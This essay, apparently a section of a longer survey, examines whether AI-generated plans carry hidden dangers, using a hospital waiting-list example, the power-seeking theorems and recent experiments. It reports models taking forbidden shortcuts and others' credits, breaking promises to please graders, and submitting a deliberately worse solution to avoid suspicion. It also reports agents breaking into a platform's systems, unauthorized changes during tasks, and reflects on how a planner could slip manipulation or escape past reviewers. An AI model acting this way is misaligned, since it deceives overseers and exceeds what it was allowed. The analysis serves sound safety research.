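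The list is better evidence than the refusal, because GPT-4o wrote it before Thorstad had suggested anything terrible. It is easier to reject mass infection when someone names it than to notice a harm that nobody has mentioned. The list suggests that *h* is low for a model of this kind. But GPT-4o couldn't test which of its strategies would cure cancer, so they hadn't been filtered for success.

### What the theorems prove

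Mathematical results on power-seeking seem at first to prove premise 2. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making choices. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and its action in each state affects where it goes next. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes discounted reward.

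In the paper's main example, the agent can shut down forever, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has two states that the agent can move between once inside. It can stay in either state of the right room but in only one state of the left room.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

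Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the right-hand room from which the agent can settle in either place has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

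The central proof starts with any reward function that makes going left better than going right, and swaps the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. Going right is then better, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. Every reward function that favors left therefore has a partner that favors right. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favor right as favor left, which is the paper's definition of "most".

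The proof requires a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a relabeled copy of the smaller one. The agent must also have no other route to either set. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make this kind of condition hard to meet. Their result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run applies more widely. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state forever, so they tend to avoid shutdown if they can settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying alive over dying at once, because a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes.

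Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved a more general result about *retargetable* decision-makers, which a change of goal can redirect from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a system will either shut down or end in one of three other outcomes, and it picks the outcome with the highest value under its goal. If a goal leads it to shut down, swapping the value of shutdown with that of any other outcome produces a goal that leads it to that outcome instead. So when we shuffle a goal's values among the four outcomes, at least three times as many of the resulting goals lead the system away from shutdown as toward it. This kind of argument doesn't require an optimal system. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* notes that a system that settles for a good-enough outcome can qualify too.

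But these results are about most *goals*, not most *plans* for one goal. We can't infer how many plans for halving waiting times involve taking over the region's clinics from the fact that most reward functions favor the right-hand room.

Counting the successful plans that include an optional harmful step is not evidence of danger unless that step helps the plans succeed. We can pair each successful plan that leaves the clinics alone with an identical plan that also takes them over. If adding the takeover never makes a plan fail, at least half of all successful plans include one. But the same argument applies to any harmless step that never makes a plan fail, such as repainting the lobby. And if longer plans are given less weight, each takeover plan counts for less than the shorter plan it is paired with.

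Keeping options open can also be good. Turner and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Their theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase right away, because breaking it leaves fewer options. In the hospital, similar reasoning would count against dismissing everyone who knows how to run the old booking system.

### From useful power to catastrophe

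Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that people who build AI usually try to choose a good reward function, while the theorems count every shuffled version of a reward function equally.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises this as one of five objections. He argues that if a theorem assumes almost nothing about the designers, the most we can learn from it is that they should use some judgment. Choosing a safe reward function may be hard, but showing that requires a separate argument.

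In the later paper, Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

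The bank example works because Thorstad has those other values. Nothing in the hospital's score would count against the robbery, so any restraint has to come from the range of plans the generator considers or from the people who read them.

Thorstad also challenges the theorem's relevance to real agents by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can move freely but never leave, and where all it does is count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going to Dreamland. If this is a good guide to real agents, we can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we also can't learn much from representing shutdown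 as a single state.

This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. The number of states in a model depends partly on who builds it, just as the weight of a plan depends on the measure. The objection doesn't show that real agents would accept being shut down, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it does.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study Sia, an imaginary agent with random desires. He finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and keep more choices open for later. The usual lists of instrumental subgoals are longer and include acquiring resources. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might *reduce* an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

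Even the tendencies that Gallow does find can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that an action opening up more choices is attractive because more plans begin with it, but unattractive because it makes the future less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Taking over every booking system in the region would give the hospital more choices, but many more things could go wrong. Gallow also challenged critics of his use of random desires to say which probabilities they would use instead. Defenders of premise 2 face the same question about plans.

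Other philosophers question the concepts behind these arguments. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that they need an account of what it means to *promote* a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the conclusion about danger. For instance, taking over the clinics might make shorter waits more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than opening evening clinics would. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This objection matters for an AI that goes on acting for years, but it need not undermine premise 2, because a written plan has no goals of its own to preserve.

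### What models do when the honest route is blocked

To test premise 2 directly, researchers could ask AI systems for many plans for hard goals and count the harmful steps. The Boston study that compared AMIE's medical plans with doctors' plans came close to this, but its goals were ordinary. Recent experiments on instrumental subgoals have mostly measured what AI agents do, which is only indirect evidence about the plans they would write for someone else to carry out.

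*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents running out of energy can each share with the other or attack to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials under the default instructions, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. A result that changes so much with the wording is also weak evidence of the model's general habits.

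In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test. They gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent has to stop a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It can scale the service back and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

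The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the standard version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official route open, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, this rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions that permitted the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points more often when it helped with the task than when it didn't, so its usefulness seems to be part of the explanation.

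The blocked version resembles an extreme case of premise 2, in which every plan that works contains a forbidden step. Models still avoided that step in 82 percent of runs, usually leaving the task unfinished. In the cloud budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and stopped. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. So most of a model's output can be acceptable even when every successful plan is bad.

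Small changes in the instructions also matter. In a follow-up on blocked tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the official route was blocked. These tasks were short, far easier than curing cancer, and didn't affect real people. A model that refuses to take another team's credits might also be more willing to suggest that its user take them.

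Generating many plans and keeping one that works can undo a model's restraint. About 12 percent of the blocked runs finished the task, and the tests were designed so that a run could finish only by taking the forbidden shortcut. If a plan generator has the same 12 percent chance on each of ten independent attempts and shows the user only one plan that works, there is a 72 percent chance that it will have a plan to show, and that plan will contain the shortcut. A generator that behaved as GPT-5.5 did in these tests would have no plan to show, however many attempts it made.

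## Search without goals and planners with goals of their own

Retrying until a plan works may present the user with a forbidden shortcut, but it doesn't hide the shortcut. A user who knows the rules can see that the plan takes another team's credits and reject it. Spotting the problem is much harder if the generator picked the plan partly because the user was likely to miss it.

Dangerous plans can therefore come from two sources. *Pure search* finds high-scoring plans without having any aims for the world. A *planner with its own goals* chooses its outputs partly to advance aims that nobody asked it to pursue. In the hospital example, a pure search might give follow-up slots to new patients simply because this shortens the median wait. A planner that aims to have more copies of itself running might add a large purchase of software licenses to an otherwise sensible plan and list it as a routine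 cost.

### How a search can exploit blind spots without having goals

Pure search can surprise experts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an automated search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal without a capacitor, a component that seemed necessary. The search found a circuit that worked. The researchers first concluded that it shouldn't work, then discovered that it was acting as a radio, picking up signals from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them. The search kept whatever produced the signal, and the experts were surprised because they hadn't thought of radio, not because anything had been hidden from them.

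A harmful plan can get past a reader in the same way, by luck. It will get past more often if the score rewards approval. Suppose ten harmful plans would each cut the median wait by 60 days, more than any harmless plan would. The chief operating officer would notice the harm in six of them and miss it in four. A generator that ranks plans only by the predicted cut scores all ten equally. If it picks one of them at random, the officer has a 60 percent chance of noticing the harm.

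Now suppose the generator multiplies the predicted cut by the chance of approval. The six plans with visible harm score zero and the other four keep their full score, so the top plan is always one of those four. The officer reads as carefully as before but catches nothing. The generator is still a pure search and has no aims for the hospital or the officer. Armstrong's "siren worlds", imagined futures that a search selects because they look good to an inspector, are an extreme case of this effect.

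Developers can accidentally make the score reward approval, for example by training the generator on people's ratings of its plans. Even a score that measures only results can favor hidden harm. A plan that the hospital abandons once nurses notice the missing patients won't halve waiting times, so the search will favor a plan whose harm stays hidden. Developers could tell the generator to assume that everyone complies, but it might then propose rotas that real nurses would refuse to work.

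With pure search, developers can try to fix this by changing the score. A planner with its own goals would have a reason to get the reader to accept its plan, whatever score the developers chose.

### Planning for situations that nobody is in

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo tried to describe a planner without goals of this kind. It takes a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and returns a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. Ngo distinguished this system, whose plans would achieve something if someone used them in the situation described, from an agent that tries to achieve things in its actual situation.

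Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was a coherent idea and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he thought ordinary training might not produce it. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people make having descendants their only aim. Similarly, a system that developers train on hypothetical problems may come to care about more than hypothetical problems. An output that would kill its operators in an imaginary world might also kill them in the real one.

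His main point was that someone could give the planner the real world as its hypothetical. It would then be as dangerous as the planner everyone was worried about, without having gained any new desires. Suppose it has been planning for imaginary hospitals, and the chief operating officer enters the network's real clinics and waiting lists. The planner runs the same calculation, and its plan may drop real patients' follow-up visits. Restricting it to imaginary hospitals doesn't solve the problem, because a plan for a hospital unlike the real one is of little use.

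Still, Yudkowsky's concession matters to the person choosing. If a planner only solves the problem it is given, and the officer isn't part of that problem, misleading the officer doesn't help it succeed. If the problem description covers the officer's habits and says the plan needs the officer's signature, misleading the officer becomes one way to succeed. Leaving the officer out of the description removes that incentive, even when everything else in it is real.

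A search without goals of its own can still lead to harm, even with no attempt to mislead. One reader of the conversation asked why people couldn't just request plans that would succeed if carried out. Another replied that somebody would still have to define success, and that the definition would inevitably miss part of what people want.

### One percent of a planner's effort

Ngo also asked whether training could lead a planner to spend 99 percent of its time on the task and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He didn't think the AI would treat these as fundamentally different activities. He compared them to moving around and thinking, which aren't fundamentally different actions for humans either, although evolution has left a significant split between them.

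Yudkowsky answered that a system is lethal if it designs microscopic machines and spends 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never completed the thought.

On this view, the total amount of such thinking matters more than its share, so a share that is safe in a weak planner may be dangerous in a strong one. Suppose it takes *T* words of reasoning to work out how to get a harmful plan past the chief operating officer, and the generator reasons for *E* words in all. To be safe, the share spent on manipulation has to stay below *T*/*E*. If *T* is 500 words and the generator reasons for 10,000, a 1 percent share is only 100 words, too few to work out the manipulation. If the generator reasons for a million words, the same share is 10,000 words, 20 times what it needs, and the safe limit falls to 0.05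 percent.

The calculation assumes that scattered thoughts about the reader add up to a scheme, but they may not. A person who spends 1 percent of the working day wondering what the boss will think doesn't usually end up deceiving the boss. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might not treat the people around it as separate from the task. For his imaginary time machine that produces paperclips, making the clips and deceiving the people nearby are both just outputs that lead to more paperclips.

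Ngo proposed measuring the danger by asking how much extra reward a system that designs tiny machines would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If it would get very little, training would not strongly favor a manipulator. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations. In the same way, training on one skill might produce others that nobody rewarded. Ngo thought this happened only because human genes pass on so little knowledge that each generation has to learn its goals afresh, and they did not discuss the point further.

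Language models change the question somewhat because they learn a good deal about how people react from human writing, whether or not this makes them better at engineering. A hospital that uses one to generate plans can't assume it is unable to predict a chief operating officer's reactions. The remaining question is whether training also rewards the model for using this ability to influence the reader.

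### The paperclip script

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) imagines a text-predicting model that seems about as far from having goals as a generator can be. It has no wants or memory, and it can't think ahead for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. When its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online.

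The user asks for a better way. This time, the model replies with a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. The user reads and understands the script but decides not to run it, because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. The user takes the original advice instead.

The essay then describes what might have happened if the user had run the script. It might have crashed, or merely ordered too many paperclips. In the worst case, copies of the model detect that they are poorly coordinated and write programs to improve this. Those programs query the model again, the better-organized ones shut down the rest, and the whole becomes a powerful system that pursues paperclips in ways that harm everyone.

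Even the original script is a simple agent, since it has a goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote the script because it looked like a good answer to the question, not out of a desire to become an agent. In the title's metaphor, optimality is the dangerous animal and agents are the means by which it does damage. The essay supports premise 3, that the harm comes from the plan and not from the planner's motives.

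Yet the user's choice prevents the disaster in the story. Anyone who can read a few lines of code can see the danger, and the model doesn't disguise it. The essay grants that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run the script. So the model's lack of goals makes human choice more effective here, even though it doesn't make the plan safe.

The essay's later examples are harder to reject. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines, which remain under the user's control until someone sends them the wrong instructions. If the user sticks to ordinary technology, the model helps improve computers, and somebody else uses them to build a dangerous AI. But that last danger isn't specific to machine search,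 since human engineers who made computers much faster would also create it.

Critics object that the essay treats agency and optimization as independent. The story gives them some support, because nobody comes to harm until the script starts a loop that tries things in the world, observes the results and keeps whatever brings in more paperclips. Such a loop is an agent by most definitions. The essay also concedes some "core shards of consequentialism" in the model, since the model worked out what the script would do and how this related to the question. If strong optimization produces agents this readily, agency and optimization are hardly independent.

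The critics seem right about this, but a system without wants could still produce the bad script. Their objection matters more for what the selector should expect afterward. An optimizer that isn't also an agent may propose the same script again, but it won't work in the meantime on making it look better.

### Harm before anyone reads the plan

The user in the story could refuse the script because nothing had happened yet, which isn't always the case. In a comment on the 2021 conversation, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described two kinds of accident that could follow a request for a plan to build microscopic robots. In one, the AI hands over a booby trap that looks like the plan. In the other, people believe the AI is still working on the plan while it is breaking out of its computer and taking over the world.

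People choose a plan only after the AI has done its work, so their choice can only protect them from a booby-trapped plan. Byrnes doubted it would do even that. The plan would have to be one that people couldn't invent but could understand thoroughly once they saw it, and he wasn't sure how anyone could be confident of telling a real plan from a trap. If they can't, the AI has to be really trying to produce the plan they asked for, and he regarded getting it to do so as the whole problem of making AI safe.

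Byrnes thought that an AI could try to break out even if it didn't want to escape at the start, because producing a sufficiently difficult plan would require something like subgoals, such as learning more about the chemistry of boron. The AI could read an article about boron, which is harmless, or it could seize more computers to study boron faster. Byrnes knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful AI would choose only harmless options.

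Bostrom makes a similar division in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, where he considers software that searches for solutions without being built as an agent. The solution may meet the user's criterion in a way that the user never intended. The search itself can also go wrong, because sophisticated software may plan how to look for a solution, including what data to gather and how to use the available computers. If it is capable enough, it might find that the best plan for searching begins by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. It would then no longer be a pure search, because it would be acting on an aim about the world that nobody gave it.

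Much less capable systems can also do harm while they search. Suppose the hospital's generator has access to the live booking system and cancels a hundred follow-up appointments to measure how quickly the slots fill up. Even if the chief operating officer rejects the resulting plan, those patients have already lost their appointments. A generator that works from a copy of last year's bookings can't do this, though its predictions may be worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before anyone could accept or reject their work.

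Plan modes like the one in Claude Code have a version of this problem. Blocking source code edits prevents one kind of harm during the search, but the commands the system runs while exploring could still cause others. Safety at this stage depends mostly on what the generator can access while it works, and somebody has to decide that before there is any plan to read.

### How training could give a planner a goal

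Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking* from *reward-seeking*, two things people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept its boat spinning to collect points. The AI had no concept of a reward, so the fault lay in the score. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and then doing it.

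A reward-seeker can behave well. Meinke gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that does nothing but pass the tests. It expects the graders to notice, so it does the job properly. Another model might do the job properly without thinking about graders. Their code would look the same, but the reward-seeker may cheat once it expects to get away with it. Meinke thinks this is what went wrong in the July incident. Training surely hadn't rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, but models that pursue high scores found a new way to pursue them.

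For hospital plans, reward hacking corresponds to a pure search with a bad score. A reward-seeker is already a planner with its own goal, because it aims to get a high score from a grader, while the hospital asked for shorter waits.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this goal in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers changed what the models believed, rather than asking them what they cared about or telling them what a grader wanted, because a capable model may recognize either of those as a test and act accordingly.

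To do this, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that the automated grader rewards one style of programming while users prefer another. The other copy read the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared

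rate of style *X* when the grader wants *X* and users don't − rate of style *X* when users want *X* and the grader doesn't.

A positive number means the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents had to show those preferences conflicting with somebody else's, because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes might act as if users like it too. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

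Across 14 sets of programming tasks, versions of o3 from later in the run sided more with the grader, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, with no grader involved, so the models had apparently become more sensitive to graders in particular.

The researchers also ran a test with more at stake than programming style, in which a model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewards completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. With documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completed tasks, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. An early version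 did so 40 percent of the time in the first case and 24 percent in the second, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. It may already have been acting as though graders reward finished work above all. Its honesty in the other condition isn't very reassuring either, because it depended heavily on what the model predicted would score well.

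These versions of o3 never had safety training, so the figures don't show how the released model behaved. The tests were also mostly programming tasks scored by an automated grader. A chief operating officer who approves a plan could resemble either the grader in the experiment or the user. If the generator treats the officer as a grader, it may hide the plan's flaws. If it treats the officer as a user, it may favor whatever scored well in training over what the officer wants.

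At least one model has reportedly adjusted its work to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic document about Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorization and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A pure search that ranked solutions only by accuracy would have submitted the perfect one, and anyone checking would have been more likely to notice.

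Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, suggests one reason training might produce a goal like this. Its mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework against training runs on several models.

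Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at one type of task. A habit that helps only with that task has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 types of task, each specialized habit has only 100 chances, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can still earn reward in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also how they make a model useful for many jobs.

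The evidence is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and didn't find it. This was a course project on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically create a reward-seeker. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other open models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and kept cheating on new tasks with a different structure, but they didn't show the egregious misbehavior that some researchers had feared.

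One reader of the 2021 conversation was more hopeful. If developers reward a system for competent answers while people can still understand them, its competence may carry over to questions people can't judge, and the reader asked why good values wouldn't carry over too. Another reader replied that good values aren't much more complicated than competence but are harder to reward reliably. Almost any demanding long-term task rewards competence, while very few reward signals favor what people actually want over what merely earns the reward. The conditional honesty of the late o3 version fits this reply.

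Wanting approval is a fairly limited goal. A reward-seeking generator has a reason to conceal that the hospital plan drops follow-up visits, but no reason to drop them unless this improves its score, and it doesn't need the software licenses. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such motives may be unstable. A system might adopt an ambitious long-term goal by chance, because someone gives it a very ambitious task, or because seeking reward makes little sense once it is in use and it starts to reflect on what else to pursue. If copies of the system share a memory, one copy could pass the new goal to the others. This is conjecture, and the o3 experiment didn't test it. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

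### Choosing without knowing the source

The chief operating officer usually can't tell from a plan which kind of system wrote it. A plan that moves follow-up slots to new patients looks the same whether a search found it or a planner chose it because it was hard to fault. But a careful reader's usual precautions, such as asking questions and requesting alternatives, work differently in the two cases.

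| What the selector does | With a pure search | With a planner that has its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Spots a harmful step and rejects the plan | Prevents that harm. Harm that is hard to see still gets through, especially if the score rewards approval. | Prevents that harm, but the planner may have picked plans whose harm is hard to see. |
| Asks for a new plan without the harmful step | The search adds the condition and tries again. A different harm may take its place. | The request may also teach the planner what the selector checks. |
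| Asks the generator what the plan would do | The answer may be wrong or incomplete, but nothing slants it unless the score or training rewards approval. | The planner may give whatever answer makes approval more likely. |
| Trusts the generator because earlier plans went well | This is reasonable evidence if the requests and the search strength are similar. | This is weaker evidence, because the planner may behave well until a better opportunity comes. |
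| Rejects every plan | Prevents all harm from carrying out the plans, but not harm during the search. | Prevents all harm from carrying out the plans, but the planner may already have acted while it was searching. |

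## Side effects that the request left out

A plan can have harmful side effects even when its generator hides nothing. In the hospital example, the chief operating officer might have learned about the lost follow-up visits by asking, but people can only ask about dangers they think of.

### A fusion generator in every garage

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a user who asks a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works. The user shares it online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the user never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but the request gave it no reason to mention this. Other people eventually work it out, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

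The user needed to ask what strangers could do with the generator's design before posting it, since nobody can take back information once it has spread. Asking whether the generator was safe to run wouldn't have helped.

Wentworth thinks this problem is worst where AI is most useful, because people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know which safety questions to ask. Some table saws stop when they touch skin, even though most people can see how a saw might hurt them. Wentworth would like AI designers to build in similar protection, because designers have to think of a danger only once, while users have to think of it every time. If users have a 1 percent chance of forgetting the crucial question for each dangerous design, there is a 95 percent chance that they forget it at least once over 300 such designs.

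One reader replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from their mistakes. If the expected number of disasters is 0.1 in the first year and halves each year, the expected total never exceeds 0.2. This reply works well for accidents that people can learn from and repair, but less well for a published warhead design, because the first mistake is permanent.

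Another reader called the scenario a story about misuse, because the AI did what its user wanted and other people built the bombs. That seems right, and it affects the remedy, because restricting who can use GPT-N would help with the bombs but not with the follow-up visits. In both cases, though, whoever selects the plan needs to know about the harm.

A third reader pointed out a problem with models that imitate human writing. Suppose 99 out of 100 people who invent a power generator realize that it could become a bomb and keep quiet. The hundredth misses the danger and publishes, so the model has only that inventor's article to imitate.

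### Measures met in unintended ways

Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many real cases of reward hacking in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The researchers they heard from bred computer programs by keeping the best performers in each generation. One experiment scored programs on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. Many programs that plainly didn't work suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers hadn't specified that programs should leave the answer files alone, and one program had deleted them. The scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

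*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, a second AI system often reviewed the results. Some runs passed because of a persuasive write-up rather than the quality of the work. Runs in which the model cheated and exaggerated got less done but looked better to the reviewer. The researcher was deliberately pushing the models to their limits, so the account doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

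*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked whether each run had met its goal and whether it had changed anything without the user's permission. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent had also made an unauthorized change.

In many of these cases, the model guessed what an ambiguous request meant. For instance, a user asks the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and the model sends one of two emails with that subject without asking which. Without such requests, the figure falls to 4.1 percent. In a typical remaining case, the model answers a customer's email about an outage and also comments on an internal ticket nobody mentioned. The test measured only whether the model had permission to act, so it also counted actions that may do no damage, such as a stray comment.

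A model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it makes unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met their goals about equally often, in 88.1 and 87.6 percent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent.

### Ten units of speed and care

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect cases like these. In its model, the score counts only some of the attributes of the world that people value. More of any attribute is better, resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

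They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources. Using those resources on an attribute in the score would raise the score, so the optimization would not have settled.

Suppose the hospital can divide 10 units of staff time between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. The true value of a plan is √(*sc*), so a plan with no care is worth nothing, however fast it is. The score counts only *s*. The true value is 5 at *s* = 5, about 4.9 at *s* = 6, and 3 at *s* = 9. It falls to 0 at *s* = 10, where the score is highest.

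Raising the score can also raise the true value. A slow hospital that moves from *s* = 2 to *s* = 5 raises its true value from 4 to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated system for recommending content, where people valued advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. When the score counted only the first two, total value rose, leveled off and then fell below its starting point. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the score.

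Stronger search makes the omission more harmful. Suppose every division of the 10 units is equally likely in the pool of plans, and the generator shows the plan with the most speed.

| Plans compared | Average speed of the top plan | Average true value of the top plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 0.3 |

Comparing 1,000 plans instead of 100 adds less than a tenth of a unit of speed but destroys about two thirds of the remaining value, because each bit of care matters more when there is less of it. A trial with a weak search can therefore mislead the chief operating officer, since a score that gave tolerable plans when the generator compared ten candidates may give terrible ones when it compares a thousand.

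The theorem doesn't prove that the result must be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the missing attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives roughly two conditions under which optimization is sure to end badly. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the score must be able to fall very low.

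This second condition is often false in a hospital. If the law requires at least 4 units of care, the top plan has *s* = 6 and loses only 2 percent of the best possible value. Staffing rules, contracts and professional standards all set such minimums. These minimums exist because people have learned from long experience how hospitals go wrong, but nobody has written similar rules for garage fusion generators.

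The model also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If care and speed depended on different staff, maximizing speed would not affect care. Similarly, the fusion scenario doesn't fit the model very well, because the user could have had a working generator and no bomb by not publishing the design.

### Changing the score or protecting everything else

Adding care to the score solves the problem if somebody knows that care is missing and gives it a sensible weight, but adding the wrong thing can backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, which gives a large reward followed by a long period without any. If the score gives the intermediate goal even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent can earn more on average by never moving on. Suppose a hospital wants new anaesthetists only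 for the operations they will make possible. If its score also rewards training them, it might get a plan that keeps training anaesthetists and never moves on to the operations.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider keeping everything outside the score as it is, a remedy that doesn't require a complete score. Suppose the hospital spends 3 units on speed and 4 on care, and has 3 to spare. Holding care at 4, the generator can raise speed to 6, and the true value goes from about 3.5 to 4.9. But if the hospital spends 3 units on speed and 7 on care, it has nothing to spare. Moving 2 units from care to speed would raise the true value, but the rule forbids it.

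Someone also has to say what "everything else" includes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists which records each task may change, which is feasible because every email and ticket is a record in a database. A hospital could protect its follow-up appointments the same way, but it would have more trouble protecting staff morale or patients' trust, which aren't stored as records.

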